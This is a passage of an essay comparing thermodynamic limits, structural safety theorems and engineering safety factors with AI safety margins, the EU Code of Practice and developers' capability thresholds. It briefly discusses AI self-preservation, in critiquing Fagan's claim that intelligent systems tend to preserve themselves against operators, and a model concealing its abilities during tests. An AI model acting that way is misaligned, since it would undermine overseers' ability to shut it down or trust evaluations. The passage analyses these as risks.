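In the late 1990s the philosophers John Earman and John Norton challenged all such rescues in a two-part paper, *Exorcist XIV*. If a defender of the second law assumes that the demon and the gas together obey it, the demon's failure follows at once, and information adds nothing to the case for the law. Otherwise, the defender needs a new postulate that connects information with entropy, and must justify it independently. The standard argument for Landauer's principle is open to the first objection, because it assumes that total entropy cannot fall.

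Bennett replied in 2003 that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but he thought it still had explanatory value because it shows which step must release heat. Szilard and Brillouin had both accepted the second law and still identified the wrong step.

Other defenders try to derive the principle from mechanics. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) argues that it follows directly from statistical physics. The paper treats the memory and its surroundings as one isolated system, so the laws of mechanics preserve the volume of any set of states, as in the proof of Jarzynski's equation. A reset maps two memory states to one, so the surroundings must spread over at least twice as many states, and their entropy rises by at least k ln 2. The argument does not assume the second law, but it does assume that the surroundings start in equilibrium and independent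 of the memory. Earman and Norton could call that the extra postulate, though physicists already rely on it elsewhere.

Minagawa, Mohammady and colleagues give the dilemma some support in *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics* (2023). They found that Sagawa and Ueda's assumptions about measurement hold only in trivial cases, and derived new bounds without them. These bounds limit the net work after erasure to at most −ΔF − TΔS, where ΔS is the change in the entropy of the gas, the memory and the record during the measurement. If a measurement could lower that entropy, the demon might gain net work even after erasing its memory. The axioms of quantum theory permit such a measurement, so they conclude that the second law has to be imposed separately, and that any attempt to prove it from quantum theory alone ends in "pure tautology". A defender could answer that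 a real measuring device of this kind must pass its entropy to something the model omits.

Earman and Norton seem right that Landauer's principle is not independent evidence for the second law. It is more useful as a rule about what to include when calculating entropy. Entropy and information have the same units, so a physicist can add up the contributions of the gas, the memory and the surroundings. *Second law, entropy production, and reversibility in thermodynamics of information* (2017) does this explicitly, treating mutual information as the resource used to lower the gas's entropy. If the total entropy appears to decrease, the calculation has left out some part of the apparatus, like the memory in Dago and Bellon's circuit.

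### A limit on every controller

In 2000 Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a similar result for control in general, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. Let H be the entropy of a system's state in bits, which measures how uncertain the state is. Then

ΔH(with feedback) ≤ ΔH(without) + I.

The left side is the reduction in entropy that a controller achieves when it measures the system. The right side contains the largest reduction that any controller could achieve without measuring the system, and the mutual information between the system's initial state and the controller's reading.

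Suppose a dial's pointer is equally likely to be in any of eight positions, so H is 3 bits, and the controller can only turn it by a chosen number of steps. Turning it without looking leaves all eight positions equally likely. A reading that shows which half the pointer is in provides one bit. The controller can then turn the pointer into the first half whenever it is in the second, which leaves four positions, or 2 bits. No strategy can do better with that reading. If the controller could also push the pointer against a stop, it could remove all 3 bits without looking, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem limits only the further reduction that measurement makes possible.

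The theorem applies to an AI agent as much as to a thermostat, and a related argument gives a guarantee in some cases. If a lock has a random 128-bit key and an agent has received at most k bits of information about the key, the chance that its first guess is right is at most 2^(k − 128), however intelligent the agent is. The guarantee requires a truly random key and a reliable limit on leaks. It also fails for public-key encryption because the published key determines the secret one, so an attacker already has the information and lacks only the computation to use it.

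Most harm does not depend on guessing a secret, though, and entropy does not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. An autopilot that always lands an aircraft safely and one that always crashes it at the same spot can leave equally little uncertainty about where the aircraft ends up. Bounding harm the way the second law bounds work would require a quantity that measures harm and has to balance across the agent and its surroundings.

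### Energy and computation as safety limits

Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit is far too low to constrain anything, although energy is an obvious candidate because every computer needs it and no software can create it. At that minimum, one kilowatt at 300 K could erase about 3.5 × 10²³ bits per second, while a command to open the gates of a dam may need only one bit.

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, makes a more ambitious attempt to base AI safety on physics. He extends Landauer's principle from heat to other conserved quantities, and defines a system's intelligence as the goal-directed work it does per nat of information it irreversibly processes. Several principles for safety follow:

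- A system that damages its own internal structure has to pay to rebuild it, which lowers its intelligence. Intelligent systems are therefore biased towards preserving themselves.
- Humans and AI systems should form "symbiotic" pairs. In such a pair, each does at least as much goal-directed work per nat of stored information as it would alone, and at least one does more.
- Both the rate at which a system does work and the rate at which it irreversibly processes information should stay below fixed limits.

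The first principle compares two possible histories of a system by score. The claim that real systems tend towards the higher score is a separate conjecture. Even if it is true, self-preservation is hardly reassuring to an operator who may need to switch the system off, and Fagan himself regards highly intelligent systems that preserve themselves indefinitely as the harder problem for safety. The second principle covers only the two partners, so a person and an AI system could satisfy it while harming a third party.

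The limits on work and information come closest to a macroscopic guarantee, but Fagan uses them to mark out the conditions in which he thinks intelligent systems can remain stable, not as a means of enforcement. He recognises that flipping one bit can set off a large automated action, so his measure of work includes all the downstream effects of the agent's actions. This covers the dam in theory, but in practice a power meter can no longer measure the work, because that requires comparing what happens with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Fagan adds a mathematical operator to pick out the part of the effect that serves a goal, but whoever applies the theory has to choose the operator. A limit on harm would need a similar operator, which the physics does not provide.

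A more basic objection is that harmful and harmless outputs can cost the same energy. D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, calculated the least energy needed to fit a straight line to data on a computer that erases its inputs. For any such computation the minimum is

E = kT ln 2 × (H(input) − H(output)),

with both entropies in bits. The formula depends on how varied the outputs are, but not on what they mean. Suppose that a medical program answers "treat" or "do not treat", and someone swaps the two answers. Every patient now gets the wrong advice, but both entropies are unchanged, and so is the minimum energy. The same holds for any one-to-one relabelling of a program's outputs. D'Ambrosia and colleagues also note that reversible algorithms for fitting a line exist, so a computer that erases nothing can avoid even this cost.

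Limits on power and computing hardware can still restrict how many copies of a system run, how fast they work and how large a model its developers can train. Conservation of energy guarantees that a data centre without electricity computes nothing, whatever its software, but the guarantee does not cover a copy of the system running elsewhere. A power limit also cannot separate dangerous work from useful work. A human brain, for example, can plan a crime or design a bridge on about 20 watts.

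## How structures are certified from tested material properties

The certificate for a bridge or a ship combines balance laws with tested properties of the material, as the calculation for the Norwich boiler did. Most structures are harder to check than a boiler, because nobody can find out exactly what forces act inside them. If the material is ductile, meaning that it stretches before it breaks, a theorem shows that much of this missing information isn't needed to certify the structure. The strength of a brittle material depends on its worst flaw, so tests on samples can be misleading.

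### Balance laws and constitutive laws

Continuum mechanics treats a solid or a fluid as continuous matter, with a density, a velocity and a stress at every point. Its balance laws are the conservation of mass, momentum, angular momentum and energy. In a structure at rest, whether stone or steel, they require the forces on every part to cancel, and the turning effects as well.

Balance laws alone rarely determine the stresses. In three dimensions, six numbers describe the stress at a point, but the balance of forces gives only three equations. The rest of the information comes from constitutive laws, which describe how a particular material responds to load. For steel under a moderate load, the stress is Eε, where ε is the stretch as a fraction of the original length and E is the stiffness, about 210,000 newtons per square millimetre (N/mm²). A laboratory measures E by pulling a specimen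 and recording how far it stretches. The same test gives the yield strength, the stress at which the steel starts to stretch permanently. For a common structural steel, this is about 275 N/mm².

Suppose a steel wire and an aluminium wire of the same length and thickness hang side by side and hold up one weight. The forces in the two wires must add up to the weight, but that alone doesn't determine how much each wire carries. Because both wires stretch by the same amount and steel is three times as stiff as aluminium, the steel wire carries three-quarters of the weight.

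### A steel beam

A steel beam 6 metres long rests on a support at each end and is free to turn there. It carries 20 kilonewtons (kN) per metre, or about two tonnes per metre, including its own weight. The total is 120 kN, so each support pushes up with 60 kN.

Now imagine a cut through the middle. On the left half, the support pushes up with 60 kN at 3 metres from the cut, and the load pushes down with 60 kN at an average of 1.5 metres from it. The steel at the cut has to resist the difference in turning effect, called the bending moment:

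M = 60 × 3 − 60 × 1.5 = 90 kN·m.

So far the calculation has used only the balance of forces and moments. Bending squeezes the top of the beam and stretches the bottom. While the steel stays below yield, the stress grows in proportion to the distance from the middle of the beam's depth. Its largest value is M/Z, where M is the bending moment and Z, the section modulus, depends only on the cross-section. For a standard I-shaped beam 300 millimetres deep, Z is 557,000 mm³, so the largest stress is 90,000,000/557,000, or 162 N/mm². The tested yield strength is 275 N/mm², so the load could rise by 70% before the steel began to yield. Safety factors set how much spare strength is required.

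### The safe theorem

In a real building, bolts and welds hold the ends of a beam partly rigid, and nobody knows exactly how rigid. The stresses depend on this rigidity and on whether a support has sunk by even a few millimetres. Engineers deal with this uncertainty through plastic limit analysis, which *Limit analysis of strut nets* (2022) describes as a way to find the load at which a structure collapses without following how the load built up.

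According to the lower-bound theorem, or "safe" theorem, a structure will not collapse if at least one pattern of internal forces balances the loads and stays below yield everywhere, even if the actual forces follow a different pattern.

Suppose each of the two wires yields at 10 kN and the weight is 18 kN. A split of 9 kN each balances the weight and is below both limits, so the theorem guarantees that the wires hold. The guarantee is correct even though this split never occurs. If both wires stayed elastic, the steel one would have to carry 13.5 kN, which is above its limit, so it yields at 10 kN and the aluminium one carries the other 8.

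The proof compares the energy that a collapse needs with the energy available:

1. Suppose that the structure does collapse. As it starts to move, the load sinks and supplies energy. If both wires stretch by another millimetre, the 18 kN weight supplies 18 joules.
2. Any pattern of forces that balances the load would absorb exactly this energy over the same movement. The split of 9 and 9 would absorb 9 + 9 = 18 joules.
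3. But the parts that are giving way carry their full yield forces, which absorb more than the smaller forces in the safe pattern. The wires would absorb 10 + 10 = 20 joules.
4. The collapse needs more energy than the load supplies, so it cannot happen.

Step 3 requires ductility, because a part that yields must keep carrying its yield force. If the wires were brittle and snapped at 10 kN, the steel wire would break at a total load of only 13.3 kN. The aluminium wire would then have to carry the full 13.3 kN, and would break too.

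The proof also assumes that the structure deforms so little before collapse that the balance of forces can be calculated from its original shape, so it does not cover buckling, in which a slender part bows sideways under compression. A steel rod 1 metre long and 10 millimetres thick, with ends free to turn, buckles under about 1 kN of compression, although the steel would not yield until about 21.6 kN.

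Within these limits, an engineer can treat the ends of a beam as free to turn, as in the calculation above, and the beam will be safe however rigid the ends really are, provided the connections are also ductile. This is the strongest example of a guarantee that doesn't require knowing a system's internal state. Gas pressure is predictable because the differences between molecules average out, whereas this guarantee holds because a ductile structure can shift load away from a part that has reached its limit. A similar theorem for neural networks would need a counterpart of ductility, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

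### Heyman's arches

In 1966 the Cambridge engineer Jacques Heyman applied the theorem to masonry, although stone is brittle. He assumed that stone has no strength in tension and unlimited strength in compression, and that blocks never slide over one another. Under these assumptions, an arch can fail only by hinging open at its joints. A hinge can keep turning while it carries the same compression, so hinging can take the place of ductility.

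The compression in an arch follows a path called the line of thrust. Under Heyman's version of the theorem, the arch stands if any line of thrust that balances the loads fits inside the masonry. *The obstacle problem in masonry structures and cable nets* (2022) explains that the line has the shape of a hanging chain carrying the same weights, turned upside down. The Italian engineer Poleni used such a chain in the eighteenth century to assess the dome of St Peter's in Rome. For a semicircular arch of even thickness carrying only its own weight, a line of thrust fits inside the masonry if the thickness is at least about 11% of the radius. Neither the size of the arch nor the type of stone affects that figure.

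*Thrust layouts in masonry gravity structures* notes that a calculated line of thrust shows only one possible flow of force. The real line may be somewhere else, and it moves whenever the foundations settle and the joints crack.

The theorem has long worked well for arches and vaults, but Bagi writes in *When Heyman's Safe Theorem of Rigid Block Systems Fails* that neither Heyman nor his predecessor Kooharian gave a precise proof for masonry. Some later engineers relaxed Heyman's first assumption, allowing tension within the blocks but not at the joints. Bagi constructed small examples in which such blocks collapse even though a balancing set of forces exists. In one, a block tips over when the load on its corner grows too heavy. The calculation relies on friction to hold the block up and assumes that friction is unlimited, but in the collapse the surfaces separate and the friction disappears.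 Bagi grants that even an inexperienced engineer would see that her examples must fall, but she worries that a computer could certify a complicated structure with the same hidden fault.

### Average properties and worst flaws

Stiffness is an average over the material. The beam in the example sags by about 19 millimetres in the middle, which is the sum of small strains along its whole length, so a hidden pinhead-sized cavity makes no measurable difference. In their calculations, engineers can replace a material that varies on a fine scale with a uniform one of the same stiffness, a method called homogenization. But the same cavity could determine the strength of a brittle part, because a fracture starts at the worst flaw and runs through sound material.

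In 1921 the British engineer A. A. Griffith worked out when a crack will run. Take a wide plate under a stress σ, with a crack of length 2a across it. For each unit of the plate's thickness, the crack has released elastic energy of πσ²a²/E. It has also created two new surfaces, at a cost of 4aγ, where γ is the energy needed per unit area of surface. If a increases slightly, the release grows at a rate of 2πσ²a/E and the cost at a rate of 4γ. The crack runs once the first exceeds the second, which happens at a stress of

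σ = √(2Eγ/πa).

For glass, E is about 70,000 N/mm² and γ is roughly 1 joule per square metre. If a is a thousandth of a millimetre, the glass breaks at about 210 N/mm². A crack a hundred times longer reduces this to 21 N/mm². Griffith found that glass rods a millimetre thick broke at about 170 N/mm². His finest fibres, about 3 thousandths of a millimetre thick, withstood some 3,400 N/mm² because they were too thin to contain a long crack. In metals such as steel and aluminium, the material near the crack tip also deforms permanently. This takes far more energy than creating the crack surfaces, so metals usually tolerate much longer cracks.

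Nobody can measure every crack in a large part. In 1939 the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull treated the problem statistically, by comparing a brittle part to a chain that fails when its weakest link does. If each link survives with probability p, and the links are independent, a chain of n links survives with probability pⁿ. For a volume V under a uniform stress σ, Weibull's formula is

probability of survival = exp[−(V/V₀)(σ/σ₀)^m].

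V₀ is the volume of the test specimen, σ₀ is the stress at which 37% of specimens survive, and m is higher for materials whose strength varies less. Two parts of different volumes have the same chance of survival if Vσ^m is the same for both, so strength falls in proportion to V^(−1/m), while the material's stiffness stays the same. If m is 10 and specimens of 1 cubic centimetre typically break at 100 N/mm², a part of 1,000 cubic centimetres will typically break at 100 × 1,000^(−1/10), or 50 N/mm². If m is 5, the larger part will typically break at 25 N/mm².

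The formula also shows that a few successful tests prove little. A stress that breaks one small specimen in a million will break about one in a thousand of the larger parts.

Testing every finished part removes some of the guesswork about its cracks. If a sheet of glass survives a stress of 100 N/mm², Griffith's equation implies that *a* is below 4.5 thousandths of a millimetre for every crack in it. But the sheet may get a longer scratch the next day.

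### Steel that passed the wrong test

Structural steel is normally ductile. American shipyards used it in the Second World War to build thousands of welded ships, including 2,580 Liberty cargo ships and 530 T2 tankers. On the night of 16 January 1943, the new tanker Schenectady broke in two in still weather at a dock in Oregon. *Schenectady T2 tanker*, a case history by the British welding institute TWI, gives the calculated stress in the deck as only 68 N/mm². The specification for hull steel required a yield strength of at least about 200 N/mm². An official board later found that 970 of the 4,694 welded ships it considered had suffered fractures.

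*Investigation of Fractured Steel Plates Removed from Welded Ships* (Williams and Ellinger, 1949) reports tests on plates from 48 of the damaged ships. It concludes that the plates would probably have passed the tensile tests required when they were bought. Those tests slowly stretched smooth specimens, but every fracture Williams and Ellinger examined had begun at a notch, such as the corner of a hatch, a ladder opening or a faulty weld. The crack then formed a new notch as it advanced, and could run from one plate into the next.

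A different test, the Charpy test, did separate the good plates from the bad. A pendulum breaks a small notched bar, and the machine records how much energy the bar absorbs. Steel absorbs much less when it is cold. For each plate, Williams and Ellinger found the threshold temperature at which the bar absorbed 15 foot-pounds (20 joules). Among plates thinner than three-quarters of an inch, the threshold averaged 44°C in plates where a ship's fracture had started and 12°C in plates where one had stopped. The warmest confirmed fracture in a ship began at 13°C, and no plate in which a fracture started in normal service had a threshold below 21°C. These plates were therefore brittle at the temperatures the ships sailed in.

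A small anchor snapped when a lifeboat used it in a storm. In a tensile test, steel from its shank stretched by half its length before breaking, but notched bars of the same steel broke at room temperature with almost no deformation.

Shipbuilding could also change the steel after the supplier had tested it. The steel absorbed up to 48% less energy near torch-cut edges. In a related experiment, stretching a steel by 2% and then warming it for two hours raised its Charpy threshold from 19°C to 44°C.

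### The Comet's test section

De Havilland tested the Comet, the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers, beyond what the rules required. At cruising height, the pressure inside the cabin exceeded the pressure outside by P = 8.25 pounds per square inch. The rules called for a cabin designed to withstand 2P, but de Havilland designed for 2.5P and tested sections of the cabin to 2P. The company and the regulator believed that a cabin that survived this test would not fail from fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads. In 1953 de Havilland also pressurised the front section some 18,000 times before it cracked at the corner of a window. The company expected an aircraft to make about 10,000 pressurised flights in its life.

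On 10 January 1954, a Comet airliner broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. Another crashed near Naples in April after 900 flights. Investigators then put a third Comet in a tank of water and simulated flights by pumping more water into the cabin. It burst from a window corner after a total of 3,060 real and simulated flights.

The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) partly explains why de Havilland's test section lasted so long. Before the 1953 trial, the company had loaded the same section to 2P. This permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, where the stress was highest, and so reduced the stress there in every later cycle. The earlier test had in effect strengthened the section against fatigue, and no aircraft in service had received the same treatment.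 Stiff bulkheads at the open end of the section may also have changed the stresses.

De Havilland had calculated that the stress near the window corners averaged 28,000 pounds per square inch over two or three inches. Measurements on the third Comet indicated more than 40,000 at the edge. Under a single overload, ductile metal evens out such a peak, much as the steel wire passes its load to the aluminium one, so the cabin could pass the test to 2P. But the safe theorem concerns collapse under a given load and does not cover a crack that grows a little on each of a thousand flights.

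One test section could not have shown how long other sections would last anyway, because the inquiry's experts expected the fatigue lives of nominally identical structures to vary by a factor of at least nine. The court did not blame de Havilland, which had followed accepted practice.

### Where microscopic science comes in

Metallurgists control the grains and alloying elements in steel, and they study fractures under the microscope. Engineers rely on this small-scale science when they choose a material and decide how to test it, but certifying a structure requires much less information. The calculation for the beam used its load, span, section modulus and measured yield strength, so the beam would be just as safe if the accepted theory of why steel yields turned out to be wrong.

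Under the microscope, the steel in the ship plates looked like ordinary commercial plate, and no single chemical element had a marked effect on brittleness. The ratio of manganese to carbon was a slightly better guide. Requiring a ratio of at least 1.8 would have rejected 24 of the 36 plates with the highest Charpy thresholds, but also 12 of the other 36. The Charpy test was more useful, and applying it required no theory of the steel's atoms.

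However, a Charpy test result that is safe for one steel may not be safe for another. By the early 1950s engineers were using 20 joules of absorbed energy as a reference value for ship steel. Then, as TWI recounts, researchers found that steels with different alloying, grain size or heat treatment needed to absorb more energy to be safe from brittle fracture. An engineer who knows that grain size matters has a reason to recheck the old figure when a steelmaker changes the grain size. Mechanistic interpretability could help AI safety in a similar way. Even if a certificate never mentioned a network's internal parts, knowing about them could help evaluators choose a test and notice when it is out of date.

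Certifying a brittle part requires one small-scale fact, either the length of its worst crack or the probability that it has a dangerous one. This is far less detail than a description of every atom. Laboratories can measure the energy used in Griffith's criterion by breaking specimens.

The objection is most convincing before the first failure, when engineers may not know which property to test, but even then they can limit the damage. After the early ship losses, shipyards cut long slots in some decks and covered them with riveted straps, so a crack that reached a slot had no continuous steel to run through. Williams and Ellinger judged these crack arrestors very effective, wherever the crack had started.

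## Safety factors and margins, in structures and in AI

The steel beam in the previous section begins to yield at 1.7 times its working load. This ratio of the load a structure can carry to the load it has to meet is called its safety factor. It allows for weak steel, heavy snow, poor workmanship and whatever else the calculation leaves out. Since 2025, AI developers who sign a European code of practice have also had to apply a "safety margin", but the code doesn't give a figure or a unit for it.

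### Factors set by experience

The Norwich committee's limit of a sixth of a boiler's calculated strength is a safety factor of 6. The committee had only the opinions of engineers who had built boilers, and no statistics on how much boilers varied. Later in the century, the British Board of Trade limited the stress in wrought-iron railway bridges to 5 tons per square inch, about a quarter of the stress that broke the iron.

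Aircraft cannot carry so much spare metal. The American rule for airliners, 14 CFR 25.303, sets a factor of 1.5. Engineers multiply the limit load, the greatest load they expect in service, by this factor. In a sharp pull-up the limit load is typically 2.5 times the aircraft's weight, so the wings must bear 3.75 times its weight for at least three seconds without breaking. The factor dates from the 1930s and came from experience rather than a calculation of probabilities. It was also close to the ratio of breaking strength to yield strength in the aluminium alloys of the time. In 2006 a wing of the Airbus A380 broke in a ground test at about 1.45 times the limit load, and Airbus had to reinforce the wing.

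### The reliability index

A safety factor does not determine how likely a structure is to fail, because that also depends on how much loads and strengths vary. Suppose that beams of a certain type can carry 300 kN on average, and that the heaviest load in a beam's lifetime averages 200 kN. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is σR = 30 for the strength and σS = 40 for the load. A beam fails if its load exceeds its strength, which engineers call its resistance. The reliability index shows how far the average beam is from that point:

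β = (mean resistance − mean load) / √(σR² + σS²).

If strength and load vary independently, the square root is the standard deviation of the difference between them. Here it is √(900 + 1,600) = 50, so β = 100/50 = 2, and the average beam is two standard deviations from failure. If both quantities follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about 2% of beams fail. With half the scatter, the same factor of 1.5 gives a far safer beam:

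| Mean strength | Mean load | Safety factor | σR and σS | β | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 200 | 1.5 | 30 and 40 | 2 | 2 in 100 |
| 300 | 200 | 1.5 | 15 and 20 | 4 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 400 | 200 | 2.0 | 30 and 40 | 4 | 3 in 100,000 |

More uniform steel and better control of loads can therefore be worth as much as a third more strength.

These small probabilities are sensitive to errors. If the mean load on the less variable beams is 10% higher than engineers believe, β falls to 80/25 = 3.2 and the chance of failure rises about twentyfold, to 7 in 10,000. With the original mean load, the chance also rises, to about 12 in 100,000 instead of 3, if the logarithms of strength and load follow the normal curve, with the same means and standard deviations for strength and load. Engineers can hardly settle by experiment which figure is right, since they would have to watch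 some 30,000 beams to expect one failure at the lower rate.

### Partial factors

The Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, split the safety factor into partial factors for different sources of uncertainty. Designers usually multiply a structure's own weight by 1.35, and variable loads such as people, furniture and snow by 1.5. They divide the strength of concrete by 1.5 and that of reinforcing steel by 1.15. For the yielding of structural steel, the recommended factor is only 1.0, but the strength value it applies to is already conservative, because only about 5% of samples should fall below it.

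Suppose 12 of the 20 kN per metre on the beam in the previous section are permanent weight, and the other 8 come from people and furniture. The design load is then 1.35 × 12 + 1.5 × 8 = 28.2 kN per metre, which produces a bending moment of 127 kN·m. The beam yields at 153 kN·m, so it passes.

For ordinary buildings, the recommended target is a β of 3.8 over 50 years, or a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. Where a collapse could kill many people, the target is 4.3, or about 9 in a million. These figures still depend partly on experience, because committees adjusted the partial factors until new designs were roughly as reliable as older ones that had served well. The probabilities are also nominal. Engineers can use them to compare designs but not to predict how many buildings will collapse, because most collapses result from mistakes in design, construction or use, which β leaves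 out.

### What a margin presupposes

A margin of this kind depends on four conditions:

- **One scale.** Engineers can subtract 200 kN from 300 kN because load and strength are both forces.
- **A known direction of danger.** More load usually brings a beam closer to failure. But when weight holds a structure down against the wind, too little weight is the danger, so designers count only 90% of it when they check for overturning. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which fell in 1940, had an ample margin against the steady push of the wind but not against twisting.
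- **Known scatter.** Tests of many samples and long records of loads supply the standard deviations.
- **A load that does not seek the weak point.** Snow falls on strong and weak roofs alike. If the heaviest loads always fell on the weakest beams, the β of 4 in the table would drop to 2.9, and the chance of failure would rise from 3 in 100,000 to 2 in 1,000.

### The safety margin in the EU Code

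On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

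The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is for developers of the most advanced models. Under Measure 4.1, they must decide whether the large-scale risks from a model are acceptable. For most such risks, they set measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. When they apply the tiers, they must include a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk and takes account of three kinds of uncertainty:

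- The source of the risk may change after the assessment, for instance because the model becomes more capable.
- The assessment may be wrong. One cause is under-elicitation, which means that testers fail to draw out everything the model can do. Developers can also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.
- Safeguards may fail because someone gets round them, switches them off or subverts them.

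Under-elicitation, such as allowing only one attempt per problem, can make a test badly underrate a model. A model that solves a problem on 10% of its attempts has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20.

Under Measure 7.2, developers must report their margins to the EU's AI Office. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions in which their reasons for calling the risk acceptable would no longer hold, much as an engineer states a domain of validity. If one of those conditions occurs, they must update the report.

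These requirements are sensible, and the list of uncertainties is good. But the chapter gives no figure for the margin and no method for combining the three kinds of uncertainty. A building code like this would require designers to allow for snow, wind and weak steel but let them choose the safety factors.

### Buffers in developers' frameworks

Many AI developers publish frameworks with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they plan to strengthen safeguards or stop. Anthropic released the first version of its framework in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The policy also included a "6x scaling buffer", so that tests would give warning while a model still needed about a sixfold increase in scale to reach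 the dangerous level.

Anthropic could not establish this sixfold buffer, which resembles a safety factor of 6. In the October 2024 update on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to show the buffer. Its techniques could not predict one with confidence, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Some of its tests had also left out basic methods of elicitation, such as taking the best of several attempts. Even a reliable sixfold buffer would have been expressed in terms of what goes into a model, such as computing power. Anthropic would still have needed a law relating scale to dangerous abilities to know how close a model was to being dangerous.

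Anthropic has since moved away from fixed levels. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. The company writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be useful below the one for automated research. These would trigger milder precautions and so act as a buffer.

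Other frameworks contain few numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no acceptable probability for it. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds. None specified how well its safeguards had to work, for instance by setting a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

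The time between tests also affects how large a buffer needs to be, since a model can improve in the meantime. The South Korean company Naver planned to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold, but seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for committing to a regular schedule. Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, and the companies may do more or less in practice. Still, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers often fail to include the safety margins that regulatory documents such as the EU Code require.

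### Capability as a proxy for risk

A more basic criticism is that capability thresholds do not measure risk, which depends on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Ziosi and colleagues contrast them with two examples from engineering. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A capability threshold often leaves out who might misuse a model and what defences they would face. If the threshold is not linked to a particular way that harm could happen, a developer also finds it harder to show that its safeguards are strong enough.

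Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, also call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. They recommend setting thresholds with "adequate margins of safety", comparing a model's risks with a suitable baseline, and estimating both the probability and the severity of harm. They acknowledge that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a wide range rather than a clear line, but they prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds to waiting for better data.

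Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose expected harm as a common unit for misuse. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If an AI model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $45 million, so the model adds $25 million. They then scale the result by how widely available the model is, because a model that anyone can download may do more harm than one the developer can monitor.

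This would make frameworks easier to compare. OpenAI's April 2025 "High" threshold for cyberattacks described what a model can do, such as automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold referred to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

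But their calculations show that the method is far from providing an engineering margin. They chose many of the values for cyberattacks themselves, as illustrations. They put the current annual cost of cybercrime at $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A safety factor of 1.5 means little when the interval for the starting figure spans a factor of ten. They found too little evidence to set a number for biological weapons, and for automated AI research they measure the pace of progress instead of expected harm.

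### Testing one threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is partly numerical, so it is a fair test of whether the idea of a margin can apply to AI. A model can cross the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is a plausible reason for much of the change. The pace is compared with both the pace expected without significant help from AI and the fastest pace sustained over at least three generations of models before such help. In Anthropic's example, normal progress multiplies "effective scale", a combination of computing power and more efficient algorithms, by 9 in a year, so double the pace would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

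Suppose a developer measures a 27-fold increase. Since 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, this is one and a half times the normal pace, and the developer appears to be a factor of 3 below the threshold.

The measurement and the threshold use the same scale, so the developer can calculate the distance between them. However, the threshold of 81 is not a measured strength. Engineers know the strength of boiler plate because they have torn samples apart. Nobody has observed safeguards holding at a 70-fold increase and failing at a 90-fold one, so the distance from the threshold to actual harm is unknown.

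Other things being equal, faster progress probably means more danger, because it leaves less time to improve safeguards. But a slow company with poor security could be more dangerous than a faster one with good security. And if a model concealed its abilities during tests, the measured figure could fall while the danger grew.

The scatter is a more serious problem. If the developer's typical error is a factor of 1.7, the threefold gap is about two standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, and the true figure has roughly a 2% chance of being over the threshold. If the typical error is a factor of 1.3, the gap is about four standard deviations and the chance is around 3 in 100,000. The gap is the same in both cases, just as the safety factor was the same for both kinds of beam. Finding out which case applies takes many measurements, but there have been few generations of models. With only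 three readings from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times it.

In February 2026, Anthropic had to make such a judgement about its model Claude Opus 4.6. It determined that the model had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

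In AI, the load also depends on the threshold, whereas snow falls on a roof regardless of the roof's strength. AI companies are trying to speed up AI research, so they deliberately push the measured quantity towards the limit. When a threshold concerns misuse, attackers will also look for whatever the tests missed.

### The case for a crude margin

Even so, a crude margin can cover errors that developers already know about. The Norwich committee had no standard deviations either, but a valve that opened at a sixth of the pressure a boiler could withstand gave more protection than one that opened at half.

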